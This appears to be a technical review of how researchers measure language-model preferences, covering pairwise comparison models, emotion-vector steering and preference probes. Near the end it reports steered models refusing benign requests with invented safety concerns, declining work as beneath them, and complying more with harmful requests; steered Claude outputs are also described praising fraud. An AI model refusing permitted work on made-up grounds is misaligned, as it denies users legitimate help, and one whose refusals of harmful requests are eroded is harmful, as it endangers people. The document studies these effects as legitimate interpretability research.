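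Grouping pairs by predicted probability can hide a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The fitted scale predicts 50% for every pair. If the researcher picks one item from each pair at random and counts how often it wins, the average is also 50%, so the fit looks perfectly calibrated. The researcher also needs to compare the predicted and observed probabilities for each pair, for example by averaging the squared differences. This takes many answers per pair. With ten answers to an even pair, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so a 20-point error is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 answers, the standard error is 5 points.

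Splitting the pairs randomly into two halves, fitting scores to each half, and correlating the two sets of scores shows how repeatable the scores are. They can be highly repeatable even if the choices contain many cycles. Fitting only the close pairs and then predicting the distant ones is a better test of the distances between scores, because it checks whether log-odds add up along a chain.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran a test that depends on the distances between scores. In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty, the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers added gambles to the items, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's score with the weighted average of its outcomes' scores. The two were closer in more capable models. This is some evidence that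 the distances are meaningful, because correct order alone would only place a gamble's score somewhere between those of its outcomes. But even a small average gap between the two matters if the scores are close together, so it has to be judged against the spread of the scores.

### Wording, labels and answer format

A scale can fit the answers to one prompt very well and still change when the wording changes. Mazeika and colleagues argue that it changes little, because the scores from their reworded, translated and relabelled prompts correlated strongly. They compared these correlations with a baseline of random scores, which is easy to beat. Even with a correlation of 0.95, an item's scores in two versions typically differ by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to reverse the order of many neighbouring items in a list of 500.

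Their argument that order effects express indifference is also a reply to claims that such effects make preferences incoherent. But it doesn't explain the cycles in *Multiple latent orderings*, which remained statistically significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

The answer format also affects how consistent the judgements are. Xu and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles. Allowing ties increased both. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly. These judges are now several generations old, so a researcher should repeat the comparison with the model being studied.

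Repeating one prompt many times does not solve this problem. The extra samples give a more precise estimate of the answer to that wording, but the effect of the wording itself stays the same. Suppose two items are about equally likely to win, and that changing the wording shifts the log-odds between them by a standard deviation of 0.5. The uncertainty in the average log-odds across wordings is then roughly:

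| Design | Total samples | Standard error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 samples | 100 | 0.54 |
| 1 wording, 10,000 samples | 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 4 wordings, 25 samples each | 100 | 0.32 |
| 10 wordings, 10 samples each | 100 | 0.25 |

A hundred samples spread over ten wordings give a better estimate than 10,000 samples of one wording. The usual standard error for the single-wording design would be only 0.02, because it counts sampling noise but leaves out differences between wordings. With token logits, each wording needs just one call for each order of the options, so there is even less reason to use a single wording.

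The wordings should be ones that a reasonable researcher might have chosen, such as "Which would you prefer?" and "Which would you choose?". If two wordings give clearly different scores, the researcher should report both, because the wordings may be measuring different things and averaging the scores would hide the difference.

### How few comparisons can change a ranking

Neighbouring items in a ranking often differ by only one or two wins. In a design like that of Sofroniew and colleagues, each of 64 activities takes part in 126 comparisons. Suppose activity X wins 80 of its comparisons, activity Y wins 79, and X beats Y in both orders. Deleting the two results between them leaves X with 78 wins and Y with 79, against the same opponents, so Y moves above X. Those two results are 0.05% of the 4,032 comparisons.

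Scores are more sensitive to single judgements when each item has few comparisons. An item with three wins and two losses against average opponents scores about 70 Elo points above average. Without one of the losses it would score about 190 above, and without one of the wins it would be average.

Xu and colleagues found that a ranking based on only some of the available comparisons can depend on which ones are used. They ranked 20 chatbots by their win rates against a single baseline chatbot, using each of the 20 as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the chatbots had the same rank in every list, and on average 61% had the same rank in any two lists. A ranking from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the pairs agreed slightly better with human votes than a standard ranking with one baseline (rank correlations of 0.964 and 0.950, after adjusting for answer length).

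If a conclusion depends on one item ranking above another, the researcher can delete the results that most favour the higher item, one at a time, and count how many deletions it takes to reverse the order. This tests the worst case, whereas a bootstrap estimates the effect of chance. If two deletions reverse the order, the data can't establish which item ranks higher, though they aren't necessarily wrong.

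### Models with more than one scale

When a single scale fits poorly, it helps to split the log-odds into a part that fits a scale and a cyclic part. Suppose the log-odds are 1.5 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 1.0 for A over C. The closest scale has gaps of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 for the same pairs. This leaves a cyclic part of 0.5 each for A over B, B over C and C over A. The scale fits badly even though the majority choices follow the order A, B, C, with no cycle. In the 70% cycle, the scale part is zero. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) uses this kind of split and notes that a poor fit doesn't always mean intransitive preferences.

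A mixture model assumes that the language model's answers come from several scales. If a third of the answers follow the order A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A and a third follow C, A, B, then each item beats the next 67% of the time in a circle, although every order is consistent. The version in *Multiple latent orderings* works as follows:

1. Pick one of up to five scales at random, each with its own weight.
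2. With some probability, choose between the two items at random.
3. Otherwise, choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, using the scores on that scale.

The researchers held out whole pairs and measured the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The mixture usually predicted these pairs at least as well as a single scale. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and atomic half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

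Fitting a mixture of scales can show disagreements that an average hides. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, a scale with 59% of the weight gave priority to children and pregnant women, while another with 26% gave priority to doctors and executives over them. A single scale was enough for Gemma 4 31B's answers, and it resembled the human scale with the most weight.

The number of scales should be interpreted with caution, however. DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of 4.89 scales on the dilemmas, close to the limit of five, and the method recovered five scales less reliably than four in tests on simulated data. The researchers also acknowledge that correlated noise can look like several scales and that they have no independent evidence that the scales correspond to anything inside the models.

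A mixture of consistent orders can't produce the 70% cycle. Each order can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the circle, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200, and here they add up to 210. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, the General Preference Model, which gives each item a vector instead of a single score. In a simple version, each item has two numbers, and the log-odds of picking A over B are

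a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Setting A to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87) gives log-odds of 0.87 (a 70% chance) for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the model reproduces the cycle. But the items no longer have a ranking or a single score to compare with anything else.

Before using either model, a researcher should balance the order of the options, try several wordings and check whether a few items cause most of the misfit, as Denver did. If a more complex model then predicts held-out probabilities only slightly better, a single scale is usually the better choice, provided the researcher reports how well it fits. A mixture is worth using when it predicts clearly better and its separate scales stay similar when refitted on different halves of the data. Vectors are useful when the researcher wants to study the cycles, or to predict choices without needing a ranking.

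## Comparing scores with emotion vectors inside the model

A set of scores can predict a model's choices well without showing what inside the model produces those choices. Researchers can investigate this by taking directions in activation space that were found without preference data, measuring how active each direction is while the model reads an item, and checking whether this activity tracks the item's score. Because the directions come from other data, a match can't result from fitting them to the scores.

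The main example is the April 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for 64 activities with its internal representations of emotions.

### Building the vectors from stories

An emotion vector is a direction in activation space that represents the concept of one emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues built 171 of them as follows:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
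2. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This made 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and thoughts.
3. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
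4. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common.
5. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which its activations varied, and removed those directions from every vector. This reduces the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

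The vectors also respond to text that doesn't name an emotion. For example, in messages about taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels. The same vectors respond to the emotions of fictional characters, users and the assistant, so an active "afraid" vector doesn't show that the model is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply any subjective experience.

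### Correlating activations with the scores

The 64 activities came from eight categories: Helpful, Engaging, Social, Self-curiosity, Neutral, Aversive, Misaligned and Unsafe. Elo scores from the 4,032 comparisons ranged from 521 to 2885. In a separate prompt, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model "How would you feel about …?" for each activity and recorded the activations on the words describing it, before the model answered.

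If h is the activation vector for an activity and v is an emotion vector, the activity's activation along that emotion is the projection

a = (h · v) / |v|

where h · v is the dot product and |v| is the length of v. Each emotion then has 64 activations to compare with the 64 Elo scores. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile", on a scale from −1 to 1. A straight line through the "blissful" activations therefore accounts for about half of the variance in the scores.

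Sofroniew and colleagues published the values for every activity. The following selection includes some clear exceptions to the overall pattern:

| Activity | Category | Elo | "Blissful" | "Hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly admit when uncertain or possibly wrong | Engaging | 2885 | 0.004 | −0.008 |
| Be trusted with something important to someone | Social | 2465 | 0.009 | −0.001 |
| Brainstorm wild and creative ideas | Helpful | 2023 | 0.038 | −0.013 |
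| Format data into tables and spreadsheets | Neutral | 1374 | 0.008 | −0.009 |
| Work on something genuinely boring | Aversive | 1159 | 0.023 | −0.024 |
| Help someone stalk and harass their ex-partner | Unsafe | 596 | −0.013 | 0.029 |
| Help someone defraud elderly people | Unsafe | 583 | −0.009 | 0.022 |
| Assist with planning a terrorist attack | Unsafe | 568 | −0.006 | 0.005 |

The activity with the highest score had a lower "blissful" activation than formatting spreadsheets. Boring work also had a higher "blissful" activation than being trusted with something important, although the model strongly preferred being trusted. The "hostile" vector was most active for stalking an ex-partner and barely active for planning a terrorist attack, even though the two have similar scores. The vector may respond to hostility in the activity described, such as the stalker's, rather than to anything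 like the model's own reaction.

Testing 171 vectors also makes it easier to find a high correlation by luck. If none of the vectors had any relation to the scores, the strongest of 171 independent correlations across 64 activities would typically be about 0.35 in size. The correlations for "blissful" and "hostile" are about twice that, so luck in picking the best vectors can't explain them. (This calculation treats the activities as independent, although those in the same category tend to have similar scores.)

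### Pleasantness and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or energetic they are). Sofroniew and colleagues had a Claude model rate the 171 emotions on both, and its ratings agreed closely with published human ratings for the 45 emotions they could check. They then compared these ratings with each emotion's correlation with the Elo scores. Pleasant emotions tended to correlate positively with the scores and unpleasant ones negatively (r = 0.76 between valence and this correlation). Calmer emotions also tended to go with preferred activities more than intense ones did.

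Much of the result may therefore come from a single difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Many of the vectors are also close to one another. A clustering of all 171 grouped "blissful" with 19 others, including "cheerful", "delighted" and "joyful", so their correlations are not independent evidence.

The pattern looks different in later work from the same company. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses the system card, a report that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card's analysis of task preferences, emotion-vector activations on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43 across models, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the vectors were tracking heightened engagement, not positive feeling. The two analyses used different models and may have used different tasks, so the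 cause of the difference is unclear. Still, the difference makes it risky to assume that the link between pleasant emotions and preference scores holds for other Claude models.

### Steering half of the activities

The correlation between "blissful" activations and scores could arise simply because an activity's harmfulness lowers both, so Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model.

They divided the activities into 32 to steer and 32 controls. In each run they chose one emotion vector and added it to the activations on the words describing the steered activities:

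new h = h + 0.5 × N × v / |v|

N is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. They added the vector across a range of middle layers, asked the model about all the pairs again and computed new Elo scores. They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors, chosen so that some correlated positively with preference and others negatively.

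Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Vectors that were more active on preferred activities generally raised scores more when added. Across the 35 vectors, average steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with preference.

The 64 baseline scores average exactly 1,500, which suggests that the ratings have a fixed total, as standard Elo ratings do. If the total stayed the same under steering, the 32 controls must have lost an average of 212 points in the "blissful" run, even though their activations were not steered, and the gap between the two groups must have changed by 424 points, twice the reported shift. This change comes from the 2,048 comparisons between a steered activity and a control, because comparisons within either group only redistribute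 points within that group. Reporting how often the model picked the steered activity in those comparisons, before and after steering, would show the effect without the complications of Elo.

Steering with the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers used for the main experiment, although their correlations with preference were much the same at every layer Sofroniew and colleagues tried. They suggest that later parts of the model may use the emotion information from those middle layers when choosing between the options. A high correlation at some layer is therefore not evidence that the model uses the information there. The shifts of 212 and 303 points come from the layers where steering worked best.

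### What a change in score could mean

The steering results are good evidence that adding the vectors changes the model's choices in the direction the earlier correlations predict. If steering only disrupted the model, it would be hard to explain why some emotions raised the scores and others lowered them. But the results don't show that the model's preference for the same activity changed, because steering may have led it to interpret the words as describing a different activity.

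Sofroniew and colleagues tested the model's reading by asking it to describe what an activity is like while they steered the words describing it. They tried two activities and three strengths:

| Strength | Defrauding elderly people, steered with "blissful" | Explaining science simply, steered with "hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Declined to help, offered information on protecting seniors from scams | Gave an ordinary description |
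| 0.3 | Called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity" | Said that simplifying science exposes one's own ignorance |
| 0.5 | Described brightening someone's day, with no mention of fraud | Insulted the user, with no mention of science |

At a strength of 0.3, the model still recognised the activity but described it with a different emotional tone. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, neither description mentioned the activity. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may confuse the model or degrade its perception of the text. If the model reads "help someone defraud elderly people" as something like spreading happiness, a higher score for that item is weak evidence of its preferences about fraud.

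The descriptions came from a different prompt, so the model may have kept more of the meaning when it chose between two activities. A researcher could check by repeating the preference experiment at lower steering strengths and asking the steered model which activity each option describes. If the shift remains while the model can still identify both activities, that would be much better evidence of a changed preference.

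The vectors may also represent something other than emotion. Peiris argues that a model may mainly represent the situation it is in, such as having few options left or being monitored, and that emotion vectors capture part of this because people describe situations in emotional terms. In the preference experiment, the "hostile" vector could partly represent "someone is asking for help with something harmful". Steering can't separate the emotion from the situation, because adding the vector adds everything it represents. Peiris presents the idea as a hypothesis still to be tested, and the evidence for it comes from episodes of misbehaviour, not from preference scores.

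Random directions of the same size are a useful additional control, because any large change to the activations may affect the output. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used this control on two small Qwen2.5 models that classified text as positive or negative. They steered with a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and compared its effect with those of 50 random directions. The emotion direction had less effect than the strongest random one at first, but more after they removed components common in neutral text, as Sofroniew and colleagues had done. Their changes were at most 5% of the length of the original activation, a tenth of the relative strength in the Claude experiment. The results therefore aren't directly comparable, but they show that even a direction with an obvious meaning needs checking against random ones.

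### The reversed result on Llama

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model with publicly available weights. He used the same 64 activities and the same number of stories, but had to fill in details that the original paper left out. The main differences and results were:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
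| Recorded outcome | Which of A and B had the larger logit | Probability, averaged over both orders |
| Steered layers | A range of middle layers | Layer 21 of 32 |
| Choice of 35 vectors to steer | Covering positive and negative correlations | The strongest correlations of either sign |
| Correlation with a pleasant emotion | 0.71 ("blissful") | 0.70 ("content") |
| Correlation with "hostile" | −0.74 | −0.71 |
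| Average shift from the pleasant emotion | +212 | −4.6 |
| Average shift from "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Relation between correlation and steering effect | 0.85 | −0.962 |

The correlations between activations and scores were almost the same as in Claude, with 139 of the 171 vectors having an absolute correlation above 0.3. However, steering with vectors that were more active on preferred activities lowered the average score of the steered activities, the opposite of the expected effect. Only 3 of the 35 vectors shifted the average in the direction that their valence would predict. The shifts were only a few Elo points.

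Hong attributes the reversal to the mix of activities. He reports that steering with a positive emotion such as "grateful" raised the scores of helpful and engaging activities but sharply lowered those of aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones, which made up 12 of the 32 steered activities. If, for example, those 12 lost 15 points each and the other 20 gained 2 each, the average would fall by 4.4 points. On this account, positive steering strengthens Llama's existing preferences instead of making every activity more attractive. Hong suggests that Llama's safety training is responsible.

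An earlier, smaller run gives this explanation some support. It used the same model and code but only four categories of activities, without the misaligned and unsafe ones. In that run, correlation and steering effect were positively related (0.868), and all ten vectors tested had the expected sign. "Grateful" raised the average score by 0.5 points, whereas it lowered it by 4.5 in the full run. However, the smaller run also used only 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, so the activities weren't the only difference. Steering with the new vectors on just the original four categories would test the explanation directly. Reporting the average shift for each category would also make it easier to check.

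The choice of layer may be part of the problem. Hong steered at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, while steering Claude had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Camporese found that steering the open model Qwen3-8B towards positive emotion worked only in layers 12 to 16, and that the effect "collapses or inverts" outside them. That experiment measured the emotional tone of generated text, not preferences, but it shows that the wrong layer can reverse an effect. A poor choice of layer could also explain why such a large change to Llama's activations barely moved its scores. It wouldn't easily explain why the earlier run had the expected sign, unless that run used a different layer.

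Hong describes −0.962 as evidence of a more consistent causal relation than in Claude, because its magnitude is larger. This is doubtful because he steered only with the vectors that had the strongest correlations. His data therefore contain clearly positive and clearly negative vectors with nothing in between, and leaving out the middle usually makes a correlation stronger. The emotions were also not identical, since his six most extreme vectors include "soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted", none of which is on Anthropic's published list.

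The result comes from one unreviewed report on a researcher's personal site. Hong gives the same figures in an accompanying post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, and says the code and data will be released. He developed the code with an AI coding agent, and two of his other checks gave wrong results until he fixed programming errors. He says he investigated the reversal and found no bug, but nobody else appears to have confirmed this. For now, the report is reasonable evidence that the correlations also occur in another model, but weak evidence about the direction of the steering effect.

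### Other replications

Most of the other replications from 2026 tested only the vectors, not their relation to preference scores. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build 171 vectors for Gemma-2-27B, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The main axis of valence in the vectors correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, compared with 0.66 in the original, but it appeared only with all 171 emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

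The emotion representations therefore don't depend on training a model to be an assistant. This fits Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that the vectors behave similarly in Claude before and after that training. It also means a vector can represent an emotion well in a model that hasn't been trained to have an assistant's preferences.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used only nine stories per emotion and still found strong valence correlations in two small open models, peaking at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The best layers differed greatly. In Apertus-8B, valence became visible only after the middle of the model, whereas in Gemma-4-E4B it peaked before the middle and then largely faded from the main axis. A researcher who copied the rule of reading activations two-thirds of the way through could find a clear valence axis in one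 model and almost none in the other. The stories mattered too, since those written by Gemma gave arousal correlations more than twice as high as those written by Apertus, in both models. van der Ben and colleagues did not steer the models, and name this as the most direct next step.

The only other evidence on steering preferences comes from the small trial runs that Hong used to choose a model. He tried several open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and Llama 3.1 8B was the only one in which steering moved preferences as expected in both directions. The trials used few emotions and stories, so the other models may have failed because their vectors were poor. DevMaxC's *SteerLLM* is software for running the test on newer models. It supports paired activity choices and steering on Gemma 4, but the results on its main page are about how well the vectors identify emotions.

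A new replication should try steering at several layers and strengths, include random directions, and report the shifts separately for pleasant, neutral and harmful activities. It should also use the same scoring method before and after steering.

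## Training a probe to predict the scores

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors from stories and compared them with the preference scores afterwards. A researcher can also train a probe directly on the scores. Training finds the direction in activation space that best predicts the scores, whether or not that direction resembles an emotion such as "blissful". Because the probe is trained to match the scores, the value of a probe study depends heavily on its controls.

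Gilg and colleagues provide the most detailed example. They trained probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and call the resulting direction a preference vector.

### Ridge regression from activations to scores

The researchers run each task through the model on its own, with no second task to choose from, and record the activation vector h at one token and one layer. The probe predicts the task's preference score as

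predicted score = w · h + b

where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Ridge regression chooses the w and b that minimise

Σ (score − w · h − b)² + α|w|²

where the sum runs over the training tasks. The first part is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, α.

The penalty is necessary because Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe to 4,000 tasks, while each of Gemma's activation vectors has 5,376 numbers. With more weights than tasks, ordinary regression could match every training score exactly, even if the scores were random. The penalty mostly shrinks the weights along directions in which the activations vary little from task to task. Ridge regression multiplies the ordinary weight along one of the main directions of variation by λ/(λ + α), where λ is the sum of the squared deviations along that direction.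 With α at 4,642, a direction with λ = 100,000 keeps 96% of its weight and one with λ = 1,000 keeps 18%.

Gilg and colleagues chose α using another 1,000 tasks. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.865 at α = 1,000, 0.870 at α = 4,642 and 0.862 at α = 21,544, so the choice of α within this range made little difference. An earlier post from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes rescaling every number in the activation vector to have mean 0 and variance 1 before the fit. A researcher who does this has to divide each weight by the matching standard deviation before using w to steer the original activations.

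### Choosing the token and the layer

In these models, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point, so the probe should use the activations from a token after the task. Gilg and colleagues used the marker that closes the user's message for Gemma and the last token before the reply for Qwen. On Gemma, the three positions they tried between the message and the reply gave correlations within 0.01 of one another. Averaging over the task's own tokens did visibly worse.

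The end-of-message marker also seems to affect which of two tasks Gemma chooses. When the researchers replaced the activations at that marker with those from a prompt listing the same tasks in reverse order, Gemma's choice changed in 57% of cases.

The researcher should choose the layer using validation tasks, because picking the best of many layers on the test tasks inflates the reported accuracy. In Gemma, which has 62 layers, a probe at layer 2 already reached a correlation of about 0.6. The correlation levelled off between layers 26 and 35, and Gilg and colleagues took their main readings at layer 32. But steering worked best at layer 23 and had little effect above layer 35.

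### A probe on differences scores each item separately

Instead of computing scores first, a researcher can fit a probe directly to the choices. The input is then the difference between two items' activations, and logistic regression without a constant term predicts which item wins. This looks like a way of reading a comparison from the model, but

w · (h(A) − h(B)) = w · h(A) − w · h(B)

The right-hand side is a score for A minus a score for B. The probe is a Bradley-Terry model in which each item's score must equal w · h, and like any Bradley-Terry model, it can't reproduce a cycle of preferences. Training on differences can give different weights from training on single items, but both methods produce one score per item.

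Mazeika and colleagues fitted probes to choices in this way, using Thurstone's model. Two linear functions of an outcome's activations gave the mean and variance of its utility, which were used to predict the choices. The probes were more accurate at deeper layers and in larger models, where they predicted choices almost as accurately as scores fitted without activations. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models represent utilities internally.

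The evidence for this is limited. With only 500 outcomes, a probe on an activation vector of several thousand numbers has enough weights to fit any set of scores, so high accuracy is weak evidence unless the probe is tested on outcomes it wasn't trained on. Larger models also have longer activation vectors and make more consistent choices, both of which make the scores easier to fit. Mazeika and colleagues report no comparison with a text-only probe and no steering along the probe's direction, so the probes may be predicting scores from what each outcome is about.

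*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, 2025) uses linear probes trained on differences between contrasting prompts to extract a judge model's preferences, and reports that they can outperform fine-tuned evaluators given the same amount of data. Training a probe on differences is equivalent to scoring the items separately only if each activation vector comes from a prompt with just one of the items. If both prompts contain both items, each vector can already include the result of a comparison.

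### How a reported accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61%

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained probes on the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. Given two replies to the same request, the probes predict which one a person preferred, not which one the model prefers. The paper corrects two earlier versions of itself and shows how easily a probe's accuracy can be inflated.

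The first version reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe on differences between activations. Each pair of replies produced two rows of data, the difference between their activations and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin then split the rows at random into training and test sets, so many test rows were mirror images of training rows. Reversing the sign of such a probe's input always reverses its answer, so if the probe had fitted a row in training, it automatically got the mirror image right in the test. If three-quarters of the test rows have a mirror image in training and the probe fits every training row, it will score about 90% even if its accuracy on new pairs is only 60%.

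When Kirin kept both rows of a pair on the same side of the split, the probe's accuracy was 61.5% using activations from the last of the four passes and 60.6% using all four. Always picking the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, so the probe detected a little about human preference.

The same kind of leak had the opposite effect on a probe that labelled single replies as preferred or rejected. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training set with the opposite label. The two replies shared a conversation, so the probe tended to give the test reply the other reply's label and was right only 21.75% of the time. The first version took the contrast between 84.5% and 21.75% as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. With a proper split, the single-reply probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly. When Kirin used the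 probe's scores to rank the two replies in each pair, 60.8% of the rankings were correct, almost the same as for the probe on differences.

Two other errors affected the paper's earlier results:

- A nonlinear evaluator scored 95.2% because the test always showed the preferred reply first. In the corrected run, it scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Averaging its output over both orders gave 64.7%.
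- The second version cut long conversations off at 384 tokens, which often removed the replies. This left 649 of the 8,000 test pairs with identical inputs, and the scoring rule counted every one as an error. The probe's accuracy was 56.5% as a result, and counting these ties as half right raised it to 60.6%.

A linear probe can't show whether the model stores preference as a comparison, so Kirin also trained two small nonlinear networks. One scored each reply separately and got 64.9% of pairs right, while the other took both replies together and got 65.6%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points, so the question remained unresolved under a rule Kirin had set in advance.

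### Splitting by item, topic and measurement run

Keeping both replies in a pair on the same side of the split was enough for Kirin's data, where each reply appears in only one pair. In a preference-score study, each item appears in many pairs, so the researcher has to split by item and remove from the training data every comparison that involves a test item. Paraphrases and rewrites of an item should stay on the same side of the split as the original.

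The scores can also leak information between the training and test sets. If items from both sets are compared with each other, a chance result can raise a test item's score and lower a training item's, so their errors are no longer independent. Gilg and colleagues avoided this by training on scores from one run and testing on 1,000 other tasks scored in a separate run. Even with a clean split, noise in the scores limits how accurate any probe can appear.

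Splitting by topic checks whether the probe has simply learned which topics the model likes. Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13, predicted the scores for the remaining one, and repeated this until every topic had been left out once. The correlations between predicted and measured scores were:

| Model | New tasks, familiar topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
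| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The small drop makes it unlikely that the probe only recognises particular topics. But several of the topics are kinds of objectionable request, so a probe could learn from requests about manipulating AI models that harmful tasks score low, then apply this to a category of harmful requests missing from its training data. The researchers pooled the predictions from all 14 topics before calculating the correlation, so predicting each topic's average score correctly would raise it. Reporting the correlation within each unseen topic would show how well the probe ranks tasks inside a topic.

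### How much the text alone predicts

A text-embedding model turns a passage into a vector that represents its content. Training a probe on these vectors to predict the same scores shows how much is predictable without access to the activations of the model that made the choices. The result depends on how good the embedding is. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives these correlations on unseen topics for Gemma's scores:

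| Source of the vectors | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, trained as an assistant | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-27B before that training | 0.63 |
| Small text-embedding model | 0.35 |

A reader objected that the embedding model had only 22 million parameters. The post's author then tried one with 8 billion, which did almost as well as Gemma before its assistant training. Information in the text could therefore explain much of the first comparison's apparent evidence of Gemma's own valuations.

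Gilg and colleagues used the larger embedding model as their baseline. The probes on Gemma and Qwen still beat it, by a wider margin on unseen topics. This suggests that the activations contain information about preference beyond the content of the task. It could also mean that a large model represents the content better than an embedding model does.

### Three conditions for an evaluative representation

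Gilg and colleagues distinguish descriptive representations, such as "this is a maths problem", from evaluative ones, which encode how good an option is and affect the choice. They set three conditions for calling a representation evaluative:

- Changing it changes what the model chooses.
- Its value for the same item changes when the model's preferences change.
- It has the same meaning for items that have little else in common.

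The main alternatives to the probe detecting preferences are that it detects a task's topic, its harmfulness, or how strongly the model complies with its prompt. High accuracy on held-out tasks fits all of these, so the other experiments matter more.

### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the vector to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it on the other's. At layer 23, with a vector 6% as long as a typical activation vector, Gemma chose the positively steered task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs lowered this to about 1%. Random directions of the same length had no effect. Steering only one task had about half the effect. When both tasks were benign, nearly all of that effect came from making a task less attractive, perhaps because most benign tasks already score high.

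The added vector was relatively much shorter than the one in the Claude experiment with emotion vectors. Stronger steering made Gemma's output less coherent. The researchers chose 6% after seeing the results, so the exact range from 1% to 99% is exploratory. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* had reported a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where Gemma had no firm preference. That experiment used the direction from layer 31, which probably explains much of the difference.

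Steering alone doesn't rule out that the vector represents a descriptive property of the task, such as harmlessness. Adding a "harmless" vector to a task would make the task seem safer, so the default model would choose it more often.

The better evidence comes from steering the model while it plays personas, or characters described in the prompt. The six personas included a mathematician who loves proofs, a slacker who avoids effort, and an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty. Across the six, the same vector moved the chance of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95%. A vector that represented "harmless" should have made tasks less attractive to the evil persona, and one that represented "maths" should have put off the slacker.

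The persona results are also evidence against the explanation that the vector makes Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely. If it did, steering under the evil persona should have made Gemma favour the harmful task, whichever task received the vector. Instead, Gemma chose whichever task the researchers had steered positively, including benign ones. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier turn narrowed the range only slightly, from 6–94% to 10–90%.

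The vector is harder to separate from a general willingness to do a task. Steering Gemma on ordinary requests raised its compliance with harmful ones from 0% to 65%. Steering the other way lowered its compliance with benign requests from 100% to 70%, and Gemma invented safety concerns to justify refusing. But steering also changes which of two benign tasks Gemma chooses, and strong positive steering sometimes led Gemma to turn down work as beneath it, so the vector isn't simply a switch between refusing and complying. Gilg and colleagues accept that their tests don't exclude every explanation based on instruction-following or on how much a task stands out in the prompt.

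Two other results weaken the claim that models rely on this vector. When the researchers removed it from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same. Oddly, removing random directions changed more choices. Gemma's choices must therefore also depend on other information. The paper claims that such a direction exists but doesn't claim that it is the only one.

The probe was more accurate on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering barely worked. It swung the choice probability by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, and much stronger steering did not help. This was a pilot with ten pairs, and steering a single layer may work poorly in Qwen, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. For now, only Gemma meets the condition that changing the representation changes the choice.

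### Changing what the model prefers

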